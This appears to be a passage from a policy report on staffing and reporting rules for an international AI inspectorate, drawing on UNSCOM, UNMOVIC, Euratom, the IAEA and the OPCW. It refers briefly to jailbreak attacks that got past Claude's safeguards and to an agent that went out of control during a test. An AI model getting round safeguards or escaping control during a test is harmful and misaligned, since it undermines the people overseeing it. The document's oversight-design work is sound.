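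### Borrowed inspectors in Iraq

The Security Council created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) in April 1991, after the Gulf War, to find Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles and oversee their destruction. The IAEA dealt with the nuclear programme. UNSCOM began without an approved budget, so it relied on seconded staff, whom governments lent to it and went on paying. UNMOVIC's *Compendium of Iraq's Proscribed Weapons Programmes* (2007), a history by the staff of UNSCOM's successor, records that many inspectors came from national defence laboratories. By 1998 the commission's office had over 60 people, more than 40 of them on loan. An interviewee in a United Nations oral history recalls that the UN itself paid only support staff, such as travel clerks and secretaries.

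Borrowing staff was fast. UNSCOM carried out its first inspection in June 1991, about two months after its creation. According to UNMOVIC's *Observations and Lessons Learned*, a chapter of the same history, many countries sent their very best experts in the early years but later offered less experienced ones. Governments had to agree to release people again for later visits. Most inspectors took part in only one or two inspections, and newcomers spent much of their time learning about the sites.

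The more serious problem was loyalty. UNMOVIC admits that it was sometimes hard to show that borrowed staff answered only to the commission. In January 1999 the Washington Post and the Boston Globe reported that the United States had used UNSCOM's search for hidden weapons to learn about Saddam Hussein's security services, and that this helped it choose targets for air strikes in December 1998. *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament*, in Arms Control Today, says the Clinton administration confirmed that it had installed equipment in Iraq, at UNSCOM's request, to intercept the security services' coded radio messages. The Post reported that the administration gave UNSCOM's leaders the parts about weapons and kept the rest.

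American officials replied that UN resolutions had asked governments for this kind of help, and they blamed Iraq for having the same services guard both its weapons and its leader. Iraq's complaints were also self-serving, since it had admitted in 1995 to deliberately trying to hide banned items. But its accusation of spying was at least partly right. The Security Council replaced UNSCOM in December 1999.

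The intercepts would have been just as damaging if every inspector had been a UN employee, because the US controlled the equipment and what it recorded. An AI inspectorate would face a similar risk if it borrowed testing software or computers from a member state. If that state kept copies of the logs, it could learn a rival's technical secrets without having anyone on the team.

### UNMOVIC's new rules

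A panel chaired by the Brazilian diplomat Celso Amorim reviewed the inspections in early 1999. *Letter dated 27 March 1999, from the Chairman of the Panels* (Amorim, 1999) recommended a body with "a clear United Nations identity", more staff on UN contracts and limited use of staff paid by governments. The new body was the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC). Its head, Hans Blix, included most of this advice in an organisational plan, which the United Nations (2000) published in April. Most staff would be UN employees. Article 100 of the UN Charter forbids UN employees to seek or accept instructions from any government, and forbids governments to try to influence them. UNMOVIC could use unpaid experts from governments only in special circumstances and with Blix's express approval.

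| | UNSCOM | UNMOVIC |
|---|---|---|
| Employer of most experts | Their own governments | The UN |
| Extra inspectors | Lent by governments for each mission | Trained people from over 50 countries, on short UN contracts |
| Training before a mission | A few days to a week | Several weeks |
| Equipment | Mainly from governments | Mainly its own |
| Intelligence | Selected senior staff and experts dealt with governments | One-way, from governments to UNMOVIC |
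| Analysis of findings | Same staff as inspections | Separate division |

Only Blix and one office could receive intelligence from governments. According to a Washington Institute account from before the inspections resumed, the information went to Blix and to the officer in charge of intelligence, a general from New Zealand. If it held up against other sources, they would pass it to the chief of operations and then to the chief inspector for the relevant area.

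The employment rules also loosened the tie between inspectors and their home countries. When a member of the British parliament asked in October 2002 how many Britons worked for UNMOVIC, a minister answered that there were seven full-time staff "as far as we are aware". He explained that the UN recruited them directly and did not have to tell the British government whom it employed (Hansard, 2002).

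UNMOVIC still had too few experts. About two thirds of UNSCOM's professional staff had left by April 2000. Very few people had hands-on experience of producing biological or chemical agents in bulk, and they came from a handful of countries. Blix had planned to rotate staff between inspection and analysis so that each side would understand the other's work. But once inspections began in late 2002, the two divisions competed for the same experienced people, because the field teams needed chief inspectors and headquarters needed people to write its reports to the Security Council. The institutes would recognise this difficulty, since the person who understands why an AI agent failed is also the best person to write it up.

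UNMOVIC's staff concluded that their own model, hiring people on fixed-term contracts, works better than borrowing them from governments. But they had inspected Iraq for less than four months before the 2003 war, so their model had a much shorter trial than UNSCOM's. The model also needed time to set up, and UNMOVIC had more than two years to recruit and train staff because Iraq kept inspectors out until late 2002. The new rules did not end political disagreement either. *UN Security Council Approves UNMOVIC Plan* (Rice, 2000) reports that Russia made its acceptance of UNMOVIC's work depend on the details of later plans.

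### Two inspectorates in the same plants

Civil nuclear plants in the European Union have two sets of inspectors. Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, has a system of operating records, inspections by its officials and sanctions. The preamble to its agreement with the IAEA, reproduced on Likumi.lv, takes this system as the starting point, but the IAEA must still verify for itself that no material goes into weapons. Under the older arrangements, IAEA inspectors observed Euratom inspectors or joined them in a team, so one job could occupy two people.

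In April 1992 the two organisations agreed on a "New Partnership Approach". They would plan inspections together and use the same procedures and instruments. Where possible, one inspector would do each job, and quality checks would allow both organisations to rely on the work. Each organisation still drew its own conclusions. The IAEA insisted that it was not delegating any essential inspection work or responsibility, and that it still carried out every activity its own criteria required.

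The American and British institutes did almost the opposite in 2024, when each ran a full set of its own tests. Under a partnership like the European one, they would have agreed on the tasks, divided them and then each checked part of the other's work. Suppose one team runs 300 tasks and records the wrong result for 10% of them. If the other team re-marks s of the logs, chosen at random, its chance of finding at least one mistake is about

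1 − 0.9^s.

With 22 logs, that is 90%. The second team should re-mark the original logs rather than simply run the tasks again, because a model may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next even if nobody made a mistake. This check would catch faulty marking but not faulty tasks, so each team would still need some tasks of its own.

Under an AI treaty, the US institute could do for American models what Euratom does for nuclear material in the European Union. It already has experienced staff and agreements with the companies, and an international body could use some of its work. But the body would have to take part in the tests, choose which results to check and draw its own conclusions. If it accepted American scores without checking them, other members would in effect be trusting the United States to inspect itself.

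### Parallel teams, borrowed staff or an international service

Parallel national teams, as in 2024, are the easiest to set up. Each government keeps its own pay and security rules and its secret knowledge, and two teams with different tasks may find different things. Rival countries, though, would probably each believe only their own team, and nobody would have the authority to settle a disagreement. The method also becomes impractical as membership grows. If five countries each wanted 12 days alone with a model, the company would have to wait 60 days. Countries without a testing institute would have no team, and the host state could keep some teams out, as the US did with the British for a time in 2026.

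A mixed team of seconded staff would be quicker to assemble than an international service, and could include people whom no international body could afford. In 2024 the US and UK institutes said they would explore exchanging personnel, which would have been a small step in this direction. The team could produce a single set of findings, and its members would learn each other's methods. But UNSCOM's experience suggests that governments would lend good people while interest was high and then want them back. An inspector whose next promotion depends on a ministry at home may also find it hard to report something that would embarrass it. An inspectorate could reduce both risks by paying the salaries itself, requiring at least two years' service and forbidding governments to recall anyone during an inspection.

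An international staff is more independent and retains knowledge longer, which matters when testers need to know how a company's earlier models behaved. But it takes longer to build, and the demand for wide geographical representation can conflict with the need for rare skills. The best compromise is probably close to UNMOVIC's: a permanent core, a roster of trained people on short contracts, and a few government experts for subjects the others cannot cover.

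### Clearances, nationality and pay

A security clearance from one government does not give access to another's secrets, so an international team could not work as the US institute did when it brought in the NSA. An American specialist might know that a certain attack was realistic but be unable to tell a Chinese colleague why. The UK institute dealt with a similar problem by substituting harmless viruses in its biology questions. An inspectorate could ask governments for similar unclassified tasks and have its own staff check that they were sound. It would have to refuse any task with a secret answer key, because members could not check the grading.

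Nationality would be contentious even with good rules. Iraq required UNSCOM's American inspectors to leave in November 1997. UNMOVIC found that a wide mix of nationalities made it impossible for Iraq to accuse every team of a hidden agenda. Cavanaugh and Camilleri think the UK institute could act as an honest broker on AI because neither AI superpower created it. But China might not see a British institute as neutral. UNMOVIC recalls a strong perception that UNSCOM was under American and, "perhaps to a lesser degree", British influence.

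An inspectorate could not match the pay at AI companies and would have to offer other things, such as early access to unreleased models and time for research. The UK institute has hired on similar terms. If member states topped up their citizens' salaries, they would bring back the divided loyalty that UNMOVIC had tried to end. Fixed-term contracts would help with recruitment, because engineers could join for two or three years without giving up a career in industry, but they would take knowledge of companies' systems with them when they left.

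Moving staff between industry and the inspectorate creates conflicts of interest. In 2024 the UK institute expected to take people on secondment from companies that would still employ them, which would be unacceptable in a body that could accuse those companies of breaking a treaty. Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (2026) raises the same objection to an American proposal, arguing that a review companies help to design isn't independent enough. It also argues that a federal review staffed from the intelligence agencies and influenced by technology companies would be no better.

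Inspectors should not own shares in AI companies, and could wait two years before inspecting a former employer or joining a company they had inspected. A longer wait would protect better against conflicts of interest but would deter many of the people who know these models best.

### Evaluators who stay inside the company

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, as Transformer reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Evaluators who worked at a company all year would already know how its models call tools, which METR and the institutes took a long time to work out with o1. They might also notice a powerful model that the company was using internally but had not submitted for testing. Long contact has already proved useful in the institutes' voluntary work with Anthropic on safeguards.

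Iraq is also a precedent for this. UNSCOM kept monitoring teams in Baghdad from 1994, and by 1998 the centre there had up to 100 staff. According to UNMOVIC, Iraq gave up some hidden missile projects once monitoring was fully running, and resumed banned missile work only between 1999 and 2002, when no inspectors were in the country. That is a fairly good argument for a permanent presence, though Iraq also faced sanctions and the threat of attack, which no AI company would face.

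Inspectors who share an office with a company's engineers may come to see problems as the engineers do. They may also be reluctant to report a weakness in a safeguard they helped to improve. The United Nations plan for UNMOVIC called for resident inspectors to return to New York at intervals and for headquarters staff to take their place. An AI inspectorate could rotate its residents every six months or so and leave the final verdict on a model to a visiting team.

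The American draft would put one government's evaluators inside companies, so it would not by itself give other countries any assurance. International residents would need the host state's acceptance, as IAEA inspectors do, and a state that wanted less scrutiny could object to one resident after another. Residents would also learn far more commercial secrets than a team that visits for a month, which would make them attractive targets for spies and recruiters.

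### Illustration: a four-week inspection of one model

Suppose an inspectorate has four weeks to find out whether one model exceeds a treaty's limits on hacking and biological abilities. Chip specialists from another team have already confirmed that it is the right model. The team and the numbers below are invented.

| Role | People | Employer | May see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chief inspector | 1 | Inspectorate | Everything the team holds, and relevant intelligence |
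| Agent engineers | 4 | Inspectorate (2), roster (2) | The model, its tool formats and all logs |
| Task designers | 2 | Inspectorate | Private tasks, answers and all logs |
| Subject experts | 3 | Three governments, none of them the host | Transcripts in their own field, on site only |
| Transcript reviewers | 3 | Roster | All logs |
| Grading auditor | 1 | Inspectorate | Answers and grades, without the models' names |
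| Security officers | 2 | Inspectorate | Network traffic and agents' actions, live |
| Report writers | 2 | Inspectorate | Results and logs |

Ten of the 18 are permanent staff, five come from the roster on short contracts, and three are on loan from governments. Most of the team can read the logs, because restricting them too far would hide mistakes like the ones that US AISI, UK AISI and Singapore AISI found by exchanging logs in their 2024 pilot. Only the chief inspector sees intelligence from governments, so that the reviewers don't go looking for what a government has told them to expect.

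The company provides an engineer to explain the tool formats, and the host state may send an escort. Neither may see the private tasks or their answers. But if the model has to run on the company's ordinary servers, the company could read every question, so the designers would have to stop using those tasks after the test.

In the first week, the engineers run practice tasks and repair the tools. The first full run takes the second week, while the reviewers look for technical faults. In the third week, the team repeats the run, and the subject experts work alongside the model on tasks it has failed, to see how much help it needs. In the fourth week, the auditor checks the grades, the report writers draft the findings, and the engineers keep a few days free for anything that still looks wrong.

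If everyone works five days a week, the inspection takes 360 person-days. The IAEA's model agreement limits routine inspections of a nuclear reactor to 50 person-days a year (a sixth of a 300-day inspector-year). One AI inspection would therefore take about as much time as the yearly limit for seven reactors, and companies would probably press for a limit on inspections of their models. An inspectorate that examined 12 models a year, with each person joining six inspections, would need 36 people for these roles, 20 of them permanent staff. The UK institute has many more staff than that, but the count leaves out training, research, residents and the people who check the chips.

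The team is most vulnerable to losing its agent engineers. If the host state withdrew its acceptance of both permanent engineers the day before the visit, their replacements would have to come from the roster and might never have worked with that company's tools. The first week's work could easily take two weeks, leaving no time for a second full run. The treaty should therefore provide that once an inspection has been announced, any objection to an inspector takes effect only after the inspection ends.

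## Reporting: what is shared, withheld and published

Inspectors have to decide who may read their results. The company wants to protect its secrets and the testers want to keep their questions private so they can reuse them, but other governments need enough detail to check the conclusion. In 2024 the US and UK institutes had to satisfy only the company and themselves, because no other government had a right to see their results.

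### Who saw the results, and when

US AISI and UK AISI gave Anthropic and OpenAI their initial findings before each company released its model. The institutes do not describe what they handed over, so it could have been a full draft or a few slides. They discussed their methods and findings with each other during the work, and UK AISI gave US AISI at least one unpublished attack on Claude's safeguards. Specialists from the NSA and CISA read unpublished transcripts of o1's hacking attempts.

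The institutes published their results 28 days after the release of the upgraded Claude and 13 days after the release of o1. Until then, customers had only the companies' own safety documents, which mention the government tests but not their results. OpenAI did include METR's findings in its o1 system card, so it had no general objection to publishing an outsider's results. It may not have had a final text from the institutes yet.

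The institutes updated their short summary on o1 in February 2025 and the one on Claude in March, without listing the changes on either page. Unlisted changes matter little in a web post, but they would matter more in a treaty report, because a government that the inspectorate had accused of a violation would want to know which version everyone else had read.

### Could the companies block publication?

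It is not public whether Anthropic or OpenAI could edit or veto the reports. NIST's description of its agreements with the companies does not mention publication, and neither does the UK government's summary of the April 2024 memorandum.

The Claude report states that the model's safeguards would not reliably stop a determined person. Anthropic is unlikely to have chosen to publicise this, so its inclusion is weak evidence that the company had no veto, or at least did not use one freely. But Anthropic could have accepted that sentence and had another removed without readers knowing.

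UK AISI's policy allows it to withhold some information on a company's behalf. In February 2024 it said it aimed to publish "a select portion" of its results, with restrictions on proprietary, sensitive and national security information. It did not say who decides what is proprietary.

UK AISI also withholds some information from the companies. It wants them to trust its results without learning its full methods, and it was still working out how to tell a developer about a finding that might involve national security. Within the institute, staff belong to groups with different levels of access, each with a list of named members. They use a code name for each main AI company and a separate one for each pre-deployment test.

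### What the institutes withheld

| Subject | Published | Withheld |
|---|---|---|
| British biology tests of both models | That the tests took place | Methods, results and the reason for withholding them |
| British hacking tasks | Scores for groups of tasks, short descriptions of a few | Full text and solutions of the 32 private tasks, results for most single tasks |
| British requests for help with crimes (Claude only) | Topics, and how many requests on each | The private set of 115 requests |
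| Attacks on Claude's safeguards | Success rates | Names and wording of the attacks, even of those already public |
| Agency experts' review of o1's hacking | Which agencies took part and what they discussed | Their opinions |

The UK institute published no biology results in either report and gave no reason, saying only that it was "not publishing its findings in this domain at this time". The reports also omit its biology methods, so readers can't tell even how many questions it asked. MLex pointed out the gap on the day the Claude results appeared.

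Security is the most likely reason. Detailed biology results for a new model might help somebody choose a model for harmful work, and the institute keeps its methods confidential so that nobody can manipulate the tests. It later published some biology results in its trends report, which brings together two years of testing, according to UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet*. The institute may therefore object more to publishing biology scores for one new model than to publishing them in general.

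The institutes left material out of the o1 report rather than blacking it out, and they did the same with the biology results, private tasks and attack methods in the Claude report. Blacked-out passages would have shown readers where material was missing and roughly how long it was.

The labels for the attacks on Claude are also hard to follow, because each institute made up its own. The American part of the report has Attacks 1A, 1B, 2A and 2B, while the British part has Known Attacks 1, 2 and 3 and a separate attack on agents. According to a footnote, the two sets of labels are unrelated. The American part does identify Attack 1B as Known Attack 1, but readers can't match any of the others, so this is the only attack on which outsiders can compare the two governments' results.

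The US institute was more open, partly because its tasks were already public. It published o1's result on every Cybench challenge and, in the Claude report, the full instructions it gave its automatic grader. Readers can therefore count o1's successes and confirm its score of 18 out of 40, or 45%. They cannot do the same for the UK institute's apprentice-level tasks, so they cannot tell whether o1 scored 36% or 46%. The UK institute had good reason to keep the text of its tasks secret, but it could have published a result for each one under a neutral label, such as "Task 14", without revealing much about the tasks.

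### Safety and compliance

Both reports warn against taking the results as showing whether a model is "safe or appropriate for release". The institutes tested a few areas for a short time, with methods that were still changing, and the size of a risk also depends on factors they did not study. US AISI and UK AISI add that their safeguards tests cannot determine which requests a model should refuse. Companies have different rules on this, and some responsibilities differ between the US and the UK.

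The disclaimer is true, and it also protects the institutes by making it harder for a company to advertise its model as government-approved, or for anyone to blame the testers if the model later causes harm. UK AISI's policy goes further and offers companies feedback with no warranty that the feedback is accurate.

Readers draw conclusions about safety anyway. *Bio Risks and Broken Guardrails*, a commentary on the Claude test by the advocacy group Center for AI Policy, found "significant shortcomings" in both biology and safeguards and called the questions they raised alarming.

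A treaty report would have to go beyond such a disclaimer, because governments would still need to decide whether one of them had violated the treaty. But inspectors would not have to judge whether a model is safe, which depends on who uses it, what protections surround it and how much risk people will accept, because compliance depends on the text of the treaty. If the limit were 16 of 40 named hacking challenges, inspectors could report that a model solved 18 and leave others to judge its safety.

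The inspectors would also need a way to report an inconclusive result. Because a low score is weak evidence of compliance, the report should distinguish between a model that stayed under the limit in a full set of tests and one that the inspectors could not test properly. An inconclusive result should have consequences, such as another inspection at the company's expense. Otherwise a company could avoid an accusation by supplying a model whose tools kept breaking.

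### How chemical weapons inspectors report

The Chemical Weapons Convention gives its inspectors a strict timetable:

1. Within 24 hours of finishing, the team gives the inspected state its preliminary findings in writing, with a list of the samples and documents it will take away. The team leader signs them. The state's representative countersigns, only to confirm having seen them.
2. Within 10 days of the inspection, the team writes a factual final report and gives it to the state, which may add written comments.
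3. Within 30 days of the inspection, the report and the comments go to the director-general of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW).
4. If the report contains uncertainties, the director-general asks the state to clarify them. If the uncertainties remain, or the facts suggest a violation, the director-general informs the Executive Council, a committee of member states, without delay.

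The inspected state can dispute the inspectors' account in comments placed in an annex, but it has no right to rewrite the account. An AI treaty should copy this rule, which would prevent the kind of doubt that exists about how much influence the companies had in 2024.

The inspectors report facts but do not decide whether the state has broken the convention. The director-general and the council handle the case after that. The American and British institutes also reported only their findings in 2024, but there was no council to make a decision afterwards.

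The OPCW gives its inspectors little freedom in how they write reports. Its *Revised Templates for Preliminary Findings and Final Inspection Reports* (2016) put one of four secrecy levels on each page, from unclassified to highly protected, with a space for the team leader's initials. The templates also include tables comparing what the state declared with what the inspectors verified, and fixed headings for uncertainties, incidents during the inspection and how well the state cooperated.

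Inspectors must use the heading for incidents to list any equipment the state would not let them bring in. AI inspectors could record their access in the same way, stating how many days they had, which tools the company blocked and whether they received a version of the model without safeguards. US AISI and UK AISI wrote only that they had "a limited period of access" to each model.

Some of the convention's rules would work badly for AI. The inspected state may watch everything the inspectors do and ask for copies of the information they gather about its facility. This does little harm at a chemical plant, because the owner cannot change what is in a tank by learning how inspectors measured it. An AI company that received all the transcripts would learn the private test questions and could train its next model on them.

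A month is also too long to wait in an emergency. The convention provides for quicker reports on alleged chemical attacks, in a passage reproduced in Acts Online's *Investigations in Cases of Alleged Use of Chemical Weapons*. The first is a situation report that mentions any urgent need for assistance, followed by progress reports and a final report that summarises the facts. AI inspectors would need similar reports if an agent got out of control during a test, as happened at the UK institute in July 2026, or if a model found a serious flaw in widely used software.

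### What the IAEA tells its members

The IAEA's model agreement for countries without nuclear weapons requires the agency to protect any commercial and industrial secrets it learns. The agency may give specific information to its Board of Governors and to staff who need it for their work, but only as far as necessary. It cannot publish even a summary of the nuclear material it monitors unless the Board decides to and the states directly concerned agree.

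The agency tells the inspected state what it found and concluded. For each area in which a plant keeps its accounts, the technical conclusion is the amount of material unaccounted for over a certain period, with the limits of accuracy. The AI equivalent would be a score with its standard error.

Each year, the agency's staff report their conclusions about all inspected countries to the Board, and the agency publishes a short statement. The wording depends on how much the inspectors could see. For a country that has also accepted the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access, the agency may conclude that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use. For a country with only the basic agreement, the conclusion covers only the material the country declared.

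An AI inspectorate that has tested one model submitted by a company should be equally careful. It can draw a conclusion about that model but should not certify the company, which may have other models.

If the Board finds that the agency cannot verify that a country has not diverted material to weapons, it can also report the matter to the UN Security Council, even if no one has found a bomb. A similar rule for AI would make obstructing a test less attractive.

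The public learns much less from either body about a single inspection than it learned about o1 from a 34-page report full of scores, which anyone can download. Other governments, however, can ask questions through a council or a board. In 2024 the French and Japanese governments had no such right, and as far as is publicly known they received no more detail than anyone else.

### Illustration: one report for four groups of readers

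An AI inspectorate could write one full report and give each group of readers the parts it needs. The division below is invented.

| Part of the report | Developer | Host state | Other parties | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conclusion on the treaty limit | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Scores on public tests | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Scores on private tests, with a result for each numbered task | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, except biology |
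| Private tasks, answers and transcripts | Only those behind an accusation | A sample, on site | A sample, on site | Old tasks, after the inspectorate stops using them |
| Attacks that get past safeguards | In full | Success rates | Success rates | Success rates, after a repair or 90 days |
| The developer's trade secrets | Its own | No | No | No |
| Access problems, comments and disagreements | Yes | Yes | Yes | Summary |

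The developer and the host state would receive the draft on the same day and have 10 days to comment. The other parties would receive the report on day 30, with or without comments, and the public version would follow a week later. Urgent warnings would go immediately to whoever could fix the problem, in any country.

A company could ask the inspectorate to remove a trade secret from the report. An officer who had not taken part in the inspection would decide, and the report would note any removal and the kind of information removed. If the company could decide for itself, it might well withhold its worst results by claiming they were proprietary.

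An accused company would get to see the tasks behind the accusation, because it could not defend itself otherwise. The inspectorate would then have to stop using those tasks. Losing them is acceptable if accusations are rare.

### The Claude results under these rules

If the inspectorate had tested the upgraded Claude in 2024 and obtained the same results as the two institutes, the American biology scores would be public, as they are now, because anyone could put the same public questions to the released model. The British biology scores would go to Anthropic, the US government and the other parties. The public would learn how many questions the inspectors had asked and whether the model was over the limit, which is more than the UK institute published.

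Each of the 47 British hacking tasks would be numbered and listed with its result. Readers could then see which five of the 14 apprentice-level tasks the model had solved, and whether a later model had trouble with the same five. The other parties would also get a list of every result staff had corrected by hand. In 2024 the UK institute counted some badly formatted answers as correct but did not say how many.

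The safeguards results would need the most care. With one British attack, Claude complied with 97.8% of a set of harmful requests within five attempts. Anthropic would get the wording of that attack immediately. Governments would get only the success rate, since they can judge whether the safeguards met a treaty's standard without having a working attack. The public would get the rate once Anthropic had repaired the weakness, or after 90 days if it had not. The deadline gives the company a reason to repair the weakness quickly and stops it from keeping the result secret by leaving the weakness in place.

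As the host state, the United States would not receive the results before Anthropic does under these rules, and it could not hold them back. It would probably resist this for a model that could find unknown software flaws, as its request in September 2026 suggests. The urgent warnings are meant to address that concern by letting American network operators start repairs without delaying the report to everyone else.

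### Recording disagreement between inspectors

In 2024 the two governments published their results side by side, so they did not have to agree on them. Readers can see where the two institutes differed, but not whether anyone inside either institute objected to a conclusion. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows inspectors to attach differing observations to the final report, and the OPCW's report template has an annex for them, with a heading and a blank space.

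AI inspectors would need more structure than that, because a small disagreement about scoring could decide whether a country had broken the treaty. Suppose again that the limit is 16 of 40 named challenges. A model clearly solves 15. On two others, it finds the hidden text but submits it in the wrong format. The entry might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | Do two badly formatted answers count as successes? |
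| Agreed facts | The agent found the hidden text both times. Neither answer matched the required format. |
| Majority view (three inspectors) | They count, because the model had the ability. Score: 17, over the limit. |
| Minority view (one inspector) | They do not count, because the treaty requires a correct submission. Score: 15, within the limit. |
| Effect on the conclusion | Decisive |
| What would settle it | A ruling by the member states on what counts as a success |

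The four inspectors agree on what the model did but not on how to score it. More testing might make the dispute irrelevant by producing two properly formatted answers, but the next team would still not know how to score such a case. The member states could set a rule for future inspections. Until they do, the report should give both scores on its first page. Disagreements that do not affect the conclusion could go in an annex.

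Whether to name dissenters is harder to decide. A government that knows how its citizen voted can punish or reward them. But if the names are secret, readers cannot tell whether all the dissenters come from the accused country. Without naming anyone, the report could give the number of dissenters and state whether any were citizens of the host state or had worked for the company. In a small team, these details might still identify someone, so the inspectorate would also have to protect dissenters' contracts.

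### Secrecy and the other states' ability to check

Other governments would have to take on trust anything the inspectorate kept secret. They can partly check nuclear inspections by photographing reactors with their own satellites, but they have no comparable way to examine an unreleased AI model. If the model is on sale, they can buy access and run the public tests themselves, though only with all the company's filters in place. An AI inspectorate would therefore have to show member states more of its evidence than the IAEA does.

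The inspectorate could start by proving that nobody had changed the questions after seeing the results. Before the test, it would send every party a cryptographic hash of its private tasks and answers, with a long random string added to them before hashing so that nobody could confirm a guess. If a dispute arose later, experts could compute the hash again from the inspectorate's files and compare the two. OPCW's template has a similar provision for papers, which stay at the inspected site in a sealed container with an inventory of its contents. A matching hash shows that the tasks are the original ones, but somebody still has to read them to judge whether they were fair and whether the inspectors marked them correctly.

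Experts from the other parties could check a random sample of the results on site, much as two testing teams could re-mark part of each other's work. If the inspectors had recorded the wrong result on 10 of 100 private tasks, experts who read the transcripts for a random 20 of the 100 would have about a 90% chance of finding at least one mistake.

The experts would remember some of what they read, and some come from countries with AI companies of their own. To be safe, the inspectorate would have to retire all 20 tasks. If it inspected 12 models a year, it would need 240 new tasks each year. The UK institute had only 32 private hacking tasks when it tested Claude and o1.

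The inspectorate could instead draw three of the 12 inspections by lot, after the results were in, and open only those to the experts. It would then need 60 new tasks a year. The inspectors would have reason to be careful with all their results because they would not know in advance which ones other governments would examine. But a mistake in any one inspection would probably go unnoticed, so whenever inspectors accused a country of a violation, the other parties should be able to examine the evidence without waiting for the draw.
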